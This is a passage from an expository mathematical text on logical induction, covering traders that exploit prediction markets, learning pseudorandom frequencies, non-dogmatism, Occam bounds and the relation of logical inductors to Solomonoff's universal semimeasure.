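| next 1,000 | false | −454.50 | about $4\times10^{-21}$ |
| next 10,000 | true | +4,545.50 | about $10^{191}$ |

The trader with the fixed stake makes ever larger profits and losses, so its net worth has no lower bound and it does not exploit the market. The other trader loses almost all its wealth in the fourth block, but that wealth is only 1 dollar of its own money plus earlier winnings. In the fifth block its wealth doubles about every 14 rounds, and the block is long enough to make up for the losses many times over. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this trader's strategy to Kelly betting, a rule from gambling theory for staking a fraction of one's capital.

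The market in this table has the same prices and truth values as the forecaster in the clusters example, but a logical inductor can behave like the forecaster and not like this market. With feedback, the inductor's prices have to rise during a long run of truths and fall during a long run of falsehoods, at least enough to make the average error vanish. Without feedback, the fractional trader cannot exploit the prices. The price of a cluster sentence is still 50 cents a day later, so reselling it earns nothing. If the trader keeps the shares instead, it cannot count them as wealth until the process settles them, and with 1 dollar to risk it can buy only two shares at 50 cents in a block of 10,000 sentences. Its profit then depends on how many blocks are true, while the average error depends on how many sentences are true.

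Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, sets her own calibration theorem beside these two results. It concerns a forecaster that predicts a sequence of bits one at a time and sees each bit before it predicts the next, so it always has feedback. The forecaster combines all the hypotheses in a large class, and the probability it gives to any string of bits is at least a fixed fraction of what each hypothesis gives. Kusum turns the gambler into one of these hypotheses. Where the forecaster gives probability $p$ to a 1, the rival hypothesis multiplies the forecaster's probability of the actual bit $x$ by $1 + y\,w(p)\,(x-p)$, where $w(p)$ is the weight and $y$ is a small fixed number. The product of these factors is the gambler's capital, and it cannot grow without limit, because the forecaster's probability never falls too far behind the rival's. With the same inequality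 for logarithms, Kusum obtains

$$\big|\text{average error after } n \text{ bits}\big| \;\le\; y + \frac{A_y}{y\,W_n}$$

for some constant $A_y$. Since $y$ can be as small as one likes and $W_n$ tends to infinity, the error converges to 0 on every sequence of bits. Kusum's weights depend only on the current forecast, whereas those of Garrabrant and colleagues can depend on the whole history of prices. The constant $A_y$ comes from the length of a program that describes the rival hypothesis. For logical inductors the corresponding constant depends on how much the trader can win before the market's prices stop it, and the criterion guarantees only that this amount is finite.

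## Sequences that look random

Preemptive learning shows that if a logical inductor eventually prices each sentence "digit number $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ of pi is a 7" at 10 cents, it already does so on day $n$. Proving that it ever reaches that price requires the further assumption that the digits look random. Garrabrant and colleagues define looking random using the market-generable weightings that serve as tests for bias.

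### Random relative to a market

The digits of pi are not random, since a program can compute each of them. They can only look random to a reasoner without the time to run that program, so the definition has to refer to what fast programs can detect. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ that $\Gamma$ either proves or refutes, with truth values $t_1,t_2,\dots$ as before. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency $p$* relative to a market if

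$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}=p$$

for every divergent weighting $w$ that the market can generate. If all the weights are 1, the condition means that a fraction $p$ of the whole list is true. It also has to hold for the even-numbered sentences, for the sentences that the market prices above 12 cents, and for any other part of the list that a fast program can pick out with the help of the prices.

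The prices matter because there is no limit on how long a market may take to compute them. A market that calculated each digit before pricing the sentence about it would price every true sentence at 1 dollar and every false one at 0. A weighting equal to the price would then pick out only true sentences, so the same sequence would not be pseudorandom relative to that market.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that if independent flips of a biased coin decided the truth values, the sequence would be pseudorandom with probability 1. Their framework excludes this case because a program must be able to list the axioms of $\Gamma$, but the definition is modelled on how such a sequence behaves.

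If a sequence of sentences $\phi_n$ is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ relative to a logical inductor, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to p$. This theorem is called *learning pseudorandom frequencies*, and provability induction is the case $p=1$. For example, if each $\phi_n$ gives a value for a digit of pi and the sequence is pseudorandom, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is near 10 cents when $n$ is large. The price of each sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1, when the digit becomes known.

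Recurring unbiasedness gives a short proof. Suppose that $p$ is rational and that the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is above $p+\varepsilon$ infinitely often. Then the weights $\mathrm{Ind}_{\varepsilon/2}(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)>p+\varepsilon/2)$ have an infinite sum. The average price under these weights is at least $p+\varepsilon/2$, while the frequency of truth tends to $p$. The average error therefore stays above $\varepsilon/4$ from some day on, but recurring unbiasedness requires it to keep returning close to 0. This argument fails for sentences that share truth values in large blocks. The direct proof in the 2016 paper uses a trader that, after a small change, also works for those sentences.

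### A trader that sells long shots

The paper describes a trader that buys underpriced sentences. The opposite trader, for overpriced sentences, sells a share of $\phi_n$ when the price is well above $p$. Most of the sentences it sells are false if $p$ is small, and the income from these sales more than covers what it owes on the true ones.

To bound its possible losses, the trader never has more than one share in total outstanding on sentences the deductive process has not yet settled.

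To apply this limit, the trader must determine which sentences the process has settled, which can be slow. The program may take a long time to compute $D_m$, and the trader must then check whether all truth assignments that agree with $D_m$ give $\phi_i$ the same value. The trader doesn't need the answer immediately, so on day $n$ it runs this computation for each $m\le n$ and stops each run after $n$ steps. These runs take about $n^2$ steps per sentence. If any run finishes and finds that $\phi_i$ is settled, the trader stops counting its share of $\phi_i$ as open. It never does this too early, and it eventually does it for every share, because $\Gamma$ decides every sentence in the list.

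Let $o_i(n)$ be 1 while the trader still counts $\phi_i$ as open on day $n$, and 0 afterwards. The number of shares of $\phi_n$ that it sells on day $n$ is

$$s_n=\Big(1-\sum_{i<n}s_i\,o_i(n)\Big)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\varepsilon/2}\big(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)>p+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big).$$

The bracket is the unused part of the limit. An order for day $n$ needs about $n^2/2$ such checks, one for each earlier sentence on each day so far, so a program can write it in polynomial time.

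Suppose that the market prices every sentence at 15 cents, that one in ten is true, and that $\varepsilon=0.04$. The trader starts selling at 12 cents and uses its whole limit at 14 cents or more. At 15 cents it sells one full share, waits until its check finds that the sentence is settled, sells a share of that day's sentence, and so on. It gains 15 cents on a false sentence and loses 85 cents on a true one, so its average gain is $0.9\times 15-0.1\times 85=5$ cents a share. The frequency of truth may take a while to approach one in ten, as in this made-up record:

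| Settled sales | True sentences | Income | Paid out | Balance | Worst case with one more share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.50 | 3.00 | −1.50 | −2.35 |
| 100 | 12 | 15.00 | 12.00 | +3.00 | +2.15 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 150.00 | 104.00 | +46.00 | +45.15 |
| 10,000 | 1,005 | 1,500.00 | 1,005.00 | +495.00 | +494.15 |

### From an average gain to a guaranteed one

This trader can lose 85 cents on any share it sells, whereas the traders that exploit three mutually exclusive sentences are certain to profit from each bundle. To turn this trader's average gain into a lower bound on its net worth, Garrabrant and colleagues apply pseudorandomness to the weighting formed by its own sales, $s_1,s_2,\dots$.

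The first step is to show that the trader's sales add up to infinity. If they did not, then after some day $m$ all later sales together would come to less than half a share. Every sentence sold up to day $m$ eventually stops counting toward the limit on open shares, and from then on at least half the limit is free. The price is above $p+\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days, so on the next such day the trader would sell at least half a share, which is a contradiction. This step needs $\Gamma$ to decide the sentences, because a share of an independent sentence would count toward the limit forever.

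The sales also lie between 0 and 1, and a fast program can write the formula for $s_n$. They are therefore a market-generable divergent weighting, and by pseudorandomness the fraction of true sentences among them, counted by shares, tends to $p$. Write $S_n=s_1+\dots+s_n$. From some day on,

$$\sum_{i\le n}s_i\,t_i\;\le\;\Big(p+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big)S_n .$$

Now take any world $\mathbb{W}$ that is plausible on day $n$. It agrees with $t_i$ on every sentence that the trader counts as settled, and the open shares come to at most 1, so the trader owes at most $\sum s_i t_i+1$. It received at least $p+\varepsilon/2$ for each share. Hence, for all large $n$,

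$$\text{net worth}\;\ge\;\Big(p+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)S_n-\Big(p+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big)S_n-1\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,S_n-1,$$

which grows without limit. On the finitely many earlier days, the net worth has some lowest value. That value can be well below $-1$, because a run of true sentences at the start can cost the trader several dollars, as in the first row of the table. Exploitation requires only that a floor exists, so the proof doesn't need to know how long the bad luck lasts.

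The profits may come extremely slowly. If the deductive process takes about $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ days to settle the $n$th sentence, a full share sold on day 4 stays open for about $\mathrm{Ack}(4,4)$ days, a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The trader can't sell anything else in the meantime. It still exploits the market, but the argument puts no useful limit on how long the price can stay at 15 cents.

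### What one has to assume about pi

The 10-cent price depends on the unproved conjecture that the sequence about the digits of pi is pseudorandom. Nobody has even proved that a tenth of all the decimal digits of pi are 7s, and pseudorandomness is a much stronger condition because it requires that frequency in a very sparse selection of digits, under every test that the market can generate.

The result also has an unconditional form. If a logical inductor's price for the $n$th sentence is above $p+\varepsilon$ infinitely often, then the frequency of truth among the trader's sales does not converge to $p$, since otherwise the trader would exploit the market. So whenever an inductor's prices keep departing from the overall frequency, some fast test using those prices selects sentences whose frequency of truth does not converge to the overall frequency. This holds for any efficiently computable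 sequence of decidable sentences, whatever turns out to be true of pi.

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues made the same kind of assumption in an earlier paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015). Their example was the sequence of claims, one for each $n$, that the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a 1. These numbers are all powers of 3. The first is 27, the second is $3^{27}$, and the third is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, whose first digit will probably never be known. In many sequences of numbers, including the powers of 3, the first digit is a 1 with frequency $\log_{10}2\approx 0.301$, a pattern known as Benford's law. They wanted an algorithm whose probabilities for these claims tend to that value, but they pointed out that an algorithm could pass this test by having the number built in. They therefore set a more general test, which requires the algorithm's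 probabilities to tend to the right value on every sequence whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin.

Its definition of "look like" was stricter in one respect. In any selection made by a program within a time limit, the frequency among the first $m$ selected sentences had to be within a multiple of $\sqrt{\log\log m}/\sqrt{m}$ of $p$, with a larger multiple for longer programs. Frequencies in real coin flips converge at this rate. The 2016 definition requires only that the frequency converge to $p$, however slowly, but it lets the tests use prices.

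The 2015 paper left open whether its algorithm, which passed the general test, converged at all on independent sentences, and whether a single method could pass the test and also converge to coherent probabilities. Logical inductors do both, with polynomial-time tests in place of the earlier ones. Their prices on a pseudorandom sequence of sentences approach the frequency of true sentences in it, and their limiting prices are coherent.

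### Waiting for the answers

The theorem does not yet cover the clusters, because their frequency of truth never converges, so the sequence is not pseudorandom. The quick proof from recurring unbiasedness fails for the same reason, since a weighting that selects overpriced sentences may select whole blocks.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied this problem with coins in place of digits. A forecaster has to predict the $k$th fair coin $10^{k-1}$ times before learning how it landed. The best forecast is 50%, which loses a quarter of a point per prediction under the squared-error score. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses nothing when right and one point when wrong. After a block of heads, the gambler's average loss is at most a tenth of a point, well below the best forecaster's, and after a block of tails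 it is far above. Comparing average losses therefore never settles which of the two is better. Giving later predictions less weight fixes this example, but the same weights fail if the $k$th coin has to be predicted $10^{10^k}$ times. The paper instead compares forecasters only on sequences in which each prediction is made after the outcome of the previous one is known.

*Logical Induction* applies this idea to weightings. Let $f$ be an increasing deferral function, which assigns to each day $n$ a later day $f(n)$. A divergent weighting is *$f$-patient* if there is a constant $C$ such that, for every $n$,

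$$w_n+w_{n+1}+\dots+w_{f(n)}\le C.$$

If the process settles the sentences of day $n$ by day $f(n)$, the total weight that a patient weighting has placed on unsettled sentences stays bounded.

The stronger theorem also lets the probability change from day to day. Let $p_1,p_2,\dots$ be a market-generable sequence of rational probabilities. The sentences are *varied pseudorandom* around it if, for some $f$,

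$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,(p_i-t_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}\to 0$$

for every market-generable $f$-patient divergent weighting. In that case $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)-p_n\to 0$. For example, if $\phi_n$ is the claim that the $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$th digit of pi is smaller than the last digit of $n$, then $p_n$ is 0.3 on day 13 and 0.8 on day 18. Because $p_n$ can depend on prices, it can also be half the current price of some other sentence.

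Proving the theorem takes only a small change to the trader. It compares the price with $p_n$ instead of $p$, and it counts a share sold on day $i$ as open until both its check has found the sentence settled and day $f(i)$ has passed. This bounds its total sales between day $n$ and day $f(n)$, so the sales form a patient weighting and the assumption applies to them. The rest of the accounting is the same.

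For the clusters, $f(n)=10n$ is enough, because every block that begins on day $n$ ends before day $10n$. For example, the block that begins on day 112 ends on day 1,111, before day 1,120. A patient weighting therefore gives each block a total weight of at most $C$, however long the block is. The frequency of truth becomes an average over blocks, and no single block can dominate it. If the weightings cannot predict the parity of the digits, this average tends to one half, so the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ tends to 50 cents. If the price were 60 cents instead, the trader would sell at most one share in total per block, gain 10 cents a share on average, and exploit the market.

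The theorem also has one-sided versions. If the sentences are true at least as often as $p_n$ under every patient weighting, then the price on day $n$ is at least $p_n$, up to a vanishing error, and likewise for "at most". These versions cover irrational frequencies such as $\log_{10}2$, which a trader cannot use as a threshold. For a sequence with frequency $\log_{10}2$, every smaller rational number is a lower bound on the price and every larger one is an upper bound, up to a vanishing error, so the price must tend to $\log_{10}2$.

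The function $f$ appears only in the assumption and inside the trader, so the market can be constructed without it. With blocks of length $10^{10^k}$, $10n$ grows too slowly to serve as $f$, but a function that grows like $n^{11}$ works. A forecaster that down-weights later predictions would need a different rule for each kind of block, whereas the same logical inductor's prices tend to 50 cents on both.

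## Sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted

Limit coherence applies to independent sentences, unlike the theorem on random-looking sequences, but it restricts their prices very little. For example, a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one consistent world is coherent, and it gives every independent sentence a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

*Non-dogmatism* is the theorem that a logical inductor's limiting prices satisfy $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)>0$ if $\Gamma$ does not refute $\phi$, and $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)<1$ if $\Gamma$ does not prove $\phi$. It is a version of Cromwell's rule, under which a reasoner should give probability 0 or 1 only to what is logically false or true. Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1, so someone who starts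 out certain cannot learn otherwise. Non-dogmatism concerns only limiting prices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor.

### One dollar on an open sentence

Suppose that $\Gamma$ does not refute $\phi$, but the price of $\phi$ tends to 0. A trader with 1 dollar buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another when it is below 1/8, and so on. It spends less than $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$ dollar in total, so it never loses more than its dollar. Since $\Gamma$ does not refute $\phi$, some world consistent with $\Gamma$ makes $\phi$ true, and that world is plausible on every day. After $k$ purchases the trader's shares are worth $k$ dollars in that world, so its net worth is more than $k-1$.

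If the trader happens to pay 80% of its price limit each time, its account runs as follows.

| Purchase | Price limit | Price paid | Net worth if $\phi$ is false | Net worth if $\phi$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.60 | +1.40 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.10 | −0.70 | +2.30 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | −0.75 | +3.25 |
| 10 | about 0.001 | about 0.0008 | −0.80 | +9.20 |

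If $\phi$ is independent, the trader never collects anything. It still exploits the market if the price falls to 0, because it can buy infinitely many shares for a finite sum, and at each time its gain only has to be possible in one plausible world. If the price settles at 3 cents instead, the trader stops after five purchases, and its possible gain stays below 5 dollars. The criterion therefore allows any limiting price above 0.

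For the other half of the theorem, a trader sells one share of $\phi$ when its price is above 1/2, another when it is above 3/4, another when it is above 7/8, and so on. The $k$th sale loses at most $2^{-k}$ dollars, and in a world where $\phi$ is false the trader keeps the full price of every share it sold.

### The continuous version

The trader needs orders that vary continuously with the price, so the proof divides it into parts. Part $k$ tries to buy exactly one share at prices below $2^{-k}$. On each day $i>k$ it buys

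$$\beta^k_i=\mathrm{Ind}_{2^{-k-1}}\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi)<2^{-k}\big)\cdot\Big(1-\sum_{k<j<i}\beta^k_j\Big)$$

shares, where the bracket is the part of its share that it has not yet bought. If the price is 37.5 cents one day, the indicator for part 1 is one half, so that part buys half a share. If the price then drops to 20 cents, part 1 buys its other half, and part 2, which starts at 25 cents, buys 0.4 of a share.

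Part $k$ buys at most one share and pays less than $2^{-k}$ per share, so all the parts together spend at most 1 dollar. Part $k$ has bought its full share by the time the price falls below $2^{-k-1}$. Because the price tends to 0, every part eventually buys its full share, and once $m$ parts have done so, the trader's net worth is at least $m-1$ dollars in any world where $\phi$ is true. The order for day $n$ has to define about $n^2/2$ of these purchases, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that a program can write it in time proportional to $n^3\log n$.

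The proof shows that if the trader's net worth never exceeds a whole number $B$, the trader completes at most $B+1$ shares, so the limiting price is at least $2^{-(B+3)}$. This lower bound cannot be calculated because, as in the convergence proof, the value of $B$ is unknown.

### Infinitely many axioms at once

Many theories need infinitely many axioms, and non-dogmatism for single sentences does not guarantee that all the axioms together get positive probability. Let $\Gamma$ contain only the rules of logic, in a language with a symbol "$\in$" about which $\Gamma$ assumes nothing. The axioms of ZFC describe how "$\in$" behaves if it means set membership. A market could give each axiom a limiting probability of 50%, independently of the rest. Every finite group of axioms would then have positive probability, as non-dogmatism requires, but the first $n$ together would have probability $2^{-n}$,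 and the whole theory would have probability 0.

*Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. Let $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ be a list of sentences that some program can produce, however slowly, and suppose $\Gamma$ is consistent with all of them together. Then there is a single $\varepsilon>0$ such that $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi_n)\ge\varepsilon$ for every $n$. If $\phi_n$ is the conjunction of the first $n$ axioms of ZFC and ZFC is consistent, the limiting prices assign probability at least $\varepsilon$ to the worlds in which all the axioms hold.

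A trader that bets on a single sentence is not enough to prove this, because each sentence in the list may have a positive limiting price while these prices shrink toward zero along the list. The proof needs a trader that spreads its purchases over the whole list. Garrabrant and colleagues first rearrange the list so that every sentence recurs infinitely often, in the order $\phi_1,\phi_1,\phi_2,\phi_1,\phi_2,\phi_3,\dots$. On days when the program listing the sentences is still working, they use a trivially true sentence, so that a fast program can write down each day's sentence. From here on, $\phi_n$ is the $n$th sentence of the rearranged list.

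For each $k$, trader $k$ buys at most $k+1$ shares over its whole life, all at prices below $1/(k+1)$. If $R^k_n$ is the number of shares that it may still buy on day $n$, its order for that day, once $n\ge k$, is for

$$R^k_n\cdot\mathrm{Ind}_{1/(2k+2)}\Big(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)<\tfrac{1}{k+1}\Big)$$

shares of $\phi_n$. For example, trader 9 buys up to ten shares below 10 cents, and at 5 cents or less it buys all that remain of the ten. Whatever it buys, it spends at most 1 dollar. Now suppose that the theorem fails. For every $k$, some sentence in the list then has a limiting price below $1/(2k+2)$. That sentence comes up again on some late day when its price is also below $1/(2k+2)$, and trader $k$ uses up its limit. Since $\Gamma$ is consistent with the whole list, some world that is always plausible makes all of its sentences true. The trader's $k+1$ shares are worth $k+1$ dollars there,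 whichever sentences they are in, so its net worth is at least $k$.

No trader in this sequence exploits the market alone, because trader $k$ can never gain more than $k+1$ dollars, so the proof merges them. The merged trader follows trader 2 at half scale, trader 8 at a quarter, trader 24 at an eighth, and in general trader $j2^j$ at the scale $2^{-j}$. Each trader risks at most 1 dollar before scaling, so the merged trader risks at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$ dollar. The scaled copy of trader $j2^j$ is worth at least $j$ dollars in some plausible world, and the other copies together lose at most 1 dollar, so the merged trader is worth at least $j-1$ dollars there. This holds for every $j$, so the merged trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues state the result as a lemma on *parametric traders*: in a logical inductor, no single fast program can write the orders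 of a sequence of traders that each risk at most 1 dollar while the $k$th has a plausible gain of at least $k$ dollars. The remaining trader-based proofs in this section use the same lemma.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* constructs a trader that exploits any market with unchanging prices, but questions whether gains in a single imagined world should count at all. The world in which this trader gains has no finite description, and the trader's net worth there is $-1$ most of the time, with occasional jumps to large values. The post suggests requiring that a trader's net worth tend to infinity. The traders for non-dogmatism and uniform non-dogmatism would pass this stricter test, because in a world where all the sentences they buy are true, each purchase raises their net worth and nothing lowers it.

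Both theorems would fail under a different restriction, in which exploitation counted only sets of worlds with positive probability according to the limiting prices. The price of $\phi$ could then fall to 0 without the market being exploited, because the worlds where $\phi$ is true would have probability 0. Non-dogmatism therefore depends on counting gains in every plausible world, however improbable the market makes it.

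### Higher floors for simpler sentences

The bound for a list of sentences depends on the list. Another theorem gives a bound for all sentences at once, in terms of how hard each is to describe. The *prefix complexity* $\kappa(\phi)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer output $\phi$, where the computer reads its program one bit at a time and decides for itself when to stop reading. The theorem, called *Occam bounds*, states that there is one constant $C>0$ such that

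$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)\ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}\ \text{ if }\Gamma\text{ does not refute }\phi,\qquad \mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)\le 1-C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}\ \text{ if }\Gamma\text{ does not prove }\phi.$$

Each additional bit of complexity halves the distance from 0 or 1 that the theorem guarantees. A different universal computer would change only the constant.

The trader in this proof must watch every sentence of the language, and the sentences it buys may contradict one another, so there may be no world in which all its shares pay. It therefore gives each sentence $\phi$ its own budget of $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ dollars. These budgets add up to at most 1 dollar. If coin flips supply the bits of the program, the computer outputs $\phi$ with probability at least $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$, and these output probabilities sum to at most 1 because the computer outputs at most one sentence.

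Trader $k$ buys up to $k+1$ shares of each sentence $\phi$, but only at prices below $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}/(k+1)$, so it spends at most $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ dollars on $\phi$. For a sentence with $\kappa(\phi) = 20$, that is about a millionth of a dollar, and trader 9 buys its ten shares at less than a ten-millionth of a dollar each. If the theorem fails, then for every $k$ there is a sentence that $\Gamma$ does not refute and whose limiting price is below $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}/(2k+2)$. Trader $k$ buys all $k+1$ shares of that sentence. In a plausible world where the sentence is true, those shares are worth $k+1$ dollars, while all of the trader's purchases together cost at most 1 dollar. The lemma on parametric traders rules this out.

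No program can calculate $\kappa(\phi)$ in general, so the trader estimates it by running more and more programs for longer and longer and recording the shortest one so far that outputs $\phi$. The resulting estimate of $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ only rises and never exceeds the true value, so the trader may buy later than it would with the true value, but it never overspends.

The Occam bound immediately implies non-dogmatism, since every sentence has finite complexity, but it does not imply uniform non-dogmatism. A program that outputs the conjunction of the first $n$ axioms of ZFC has to specify $n$, which for most $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits or more. For these $n$, the Occam bound shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, whereas uniform non-dogmatism keeps the price above a fixed $\varepsilon$.

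### Predicting a string of bits

The same methods show how a logical inductor treats facts that deduction cannot reveal. Suppose we add new symbols $b_1,b_2,\dots$ to the language, each of which can be true or false, and $\Gamma$ contains no axioms about them. They could stand for a series of observations. Each world then determines an infinite string of bits, and for a finite string $\sigma$ we write $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)$ for the limiting price of the sentence that the bits begin with $\sigma$. For example, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(01101)$ is the limiting price of "not $b_1$, and $b_2$, and $b_3$, and not $b_4$, and $b_5$".

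Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, provides a standard of comparison. It uses a universal computer that runs a program chosen by coin flips and may print bits forever. The *universal semimeasure* $M(\sigma)$ is the probability that the output begins with $\sigma$. It is called a semimeasure because the computer may print nothing after $\sigma$, so $M(\sigma0)+M(\sigma1)$ can be less than $M(\sigma)$. If a 30-bit program prints an endless sequence, $M$ assigns every initial segment a probability of at least $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, however long the segment is. A program can approach $M$ from below by running more programs for longer, but no program can calculate it exactly.

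Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices of a logical inductor *dominate* $M$, which means that for some constant $C>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)\ge C\cdot M(\sigma)\quad\text{for every finite string }\sigma.$$

If the bits follow a computable rule, the limiting prices of longer and longer initial segments fall to a limit above 0, so the ratio of each price to the one before it tends to 1. That ratio is the probability of the next bit given all the earlier ones, so the limiting prices come to predict each next bit with near certainty.

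Trader $k$ has a single budget of 1 dollar for all strings. Separate budgets do not work here because the strings of each length can have a total weight of up to 1 under $M$, so the total over all lengths can be infinite. Each day the trader goes through a growing list of strings and buys the sentence for a string $\sigma$ if the price is below $1/(2k+2)$ times the current estimate of $M(\sigma)$, until its dollar runs out.

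The proof shows that this trader gains in some world, without choosing that world in advance. Take $k=4$, so that the trader buys below a tenth of $M(\sigma)$. Suppose that $M(01)=0.2$ and $M(110)=0.1$. Over many days, the trader spends 25 cents on shares of "the bits begin with 01" at 2 cents each and 25 cents on shares of "the bits begin with 110" at 1 cent each (ignoring the tiny discount that it needs). It then has 12.5 and 25 shares, respectively. Their average payout, weighted by $M$, is $0.2\times12.5+0.1\times25=5$ dollars. The shares must pay at least this average for some string, and here they pay 25 dollars for strings that begin with 110.

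In general, each dollar trader $k$ spends adds at least $2(k+1)$ dollars to the average payout, so the average reaches $k+1$ by the time the trader has spent 50 cents. Some string must therefore pay at least $k+1$. Because $\Gamma$ has no axioms about the new symbols, a plausible world contains that string, and the trader's net worth there is at least $k$.

It remains to show that the trader can buy enough shares. If the limiting prices do not dominate $M$, then for every $k$ some string $\sigma$ has a limiting price below $M(\sigma)/(8k+8)$. From some day on, the estimate of $M(\sigma)$ is at least half the true value, so the price is below $1/(4k+4)$ of the estimate and the trader tries to buy a full share every day. As long as the average payout is below $k+1$, the trader has at least half its dollar left, so it can buy at least half a share. Each such day adds at least $M(\sigma)/2$ to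 the average, so the average reaches $k+1$ after finitely many days, which again contradicts the lemma.

### Why strict domination needs computability

The domination is strict, meaning that for every constant $C$ there is a string $\sigma$ with $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)>C\cdot M(\sigma)$. Constructing a trader can prove that prices are not too low compared with $M$. Strictness also requires a proof that $M$ is very small on some strings, and no trader can profit from $M$ because it is a fixed mathematical object, not a market. The proof combines uniform non-dogmatism with a fact about computer programs.

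We number all programs and call an infinite string of bits a *separator* if its $n$th bit is 1 whenever program $n$ outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 whenever that program outputs 0. If the program outputs something else or never halts, the bit can be either. No program can print a separator. If one could, we could write a program $e$ that ignores its input, looks up its own bit in the separator, and outputs the opposite. If the bit is 1, $e$ outputs 0, so the bit should have been 0. The same contradiction arises if the bit is 0.

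Logical inductors nevertheless give separators a positive probability. A program can run all programs on input 0 in parallel, listing the sentence "$b_n$" whenever program $n$ outputs 1 and "not $b_n$" whenever program $n$ outputs 0. The list is consistent because no program outputs both. By uniform non-dogmatism, there is some $\varepsilon>0$ such that, for every $k$, the conjunction of the first $k$ sentences has probability at least $\varepsilon$. The worlds in which the symbols form a separator therefore also have probability at least $\varepsilon$.

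Under $M$ the separators have probability 0. Suppose they had probability $r>0$. For a large enough $m$, the initial segments of separators of length $m$ have a total weight of at most $6r/5$. There are finitely many of these segments, so a program can contain a list of them. To find the $n$th bit of a separator, the program estimates $M$ from below until it has found a weight of at least $4r/5$ on strings of length $n$ or more that extend a listed segment. It then outputs the value of the $n$th bit that carries more of this weight. If that value were wrong, a weight of at least $2r/5$ would lie on strings that no separator begins with. The separators would then have probability at most $6r/5-2r/5=4r/5$, which is less than $r$. So the program is always right and computes a separator, which is impossible because no separator is computable.

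If $M$ dominated the limiting prices, the separators would have probability 0 under those prices too. They have positive probability, so $M$ does not dominate the limiting prices. The argument that the separators have probability 0 under $M$ does not apply to the limiting prices, because no program can approximate those prices steadily from below. A program can calculate each day's prices, but a price can later fall, so today's price need not be a lower bound on the limit.

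The same contrast holds for the completions of PA, the consistent theories that extend PA and settle every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues mention in their shorter 2017 account that logical inductors give positive probability to the set of sequences that encode these completions, while the universal semimeasure $M$ does not. This is an obstacle to reasoning about arithmetic by numbering its sentences, starting from $M$, and conditioning on one more axiom of PA each day. The probability that $M$ gives to the first $n$ axioms tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the conditional probabilities are ratios of ever smaller numbers and may behave badly.

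### The price of full consistency

Non-dogmatism also explains why a logical inductor over PA does not become certain in the limit that PA is consistent, even though it comes to trust that PA has no short proof of a contradiction. PA does not prove the sentence "PA is consistent", by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and does not refute it, because PA proves only true statements about the natural numbers. The sentence's limiting price therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1.

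The limiting price is below 1 because, if the price approached 1, a trader that sells the sentence at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on would gain without limit in some worlds consistent with PA. In these worlds a proof of a contradiction exists, but its length is a *non-standard* number, one larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The deductive process never rules these worlds out. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their theorems do not guarantee a particularly high limiting price. The Occam bounds keep it at least $C\,2^{-\kappa}$ away from both 0 and 1, where $\kappa$ is the complexity of the sentence or of its negation, but $C$ is unknown.

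The result does not extend to every consistent theory. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but proves its own inconsistency. In an inductor over that theory, the price of "this theory is consistent" must therefore fall to 0, although the sentence is true.

The same reasoning applies to a program that never halts when $\Gamma$ cannot prove this. For any computable function $f$, the price on day $n$ of "this program halts within $f(n)$ steps" converges to 0, but the price of "this program halts" converges to a positive number. In general, a true universal claim that $\Gamma$ cannot prove has a limiting price below 1, even if the deductive process eventually confirms every instance.

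## Beliefs about the inductor's own beliefs

Claims about the market's own prices, by contrast, are always eventually proved or refuted. A market is a program, so each price is the result of a finite computation, and the record of that computation proves or refutes claims about the price. For example, the sentence "the price of $\phi$ on day 1,000 is above 70 cents", abbreviated $\mathbb{P}_{1000}(\phi)>0.7$, contains the text of a program but not the result of running it, like the sentences about halting. A trader can therefore write one such sentence a day in polynomial time, however slow the market is.

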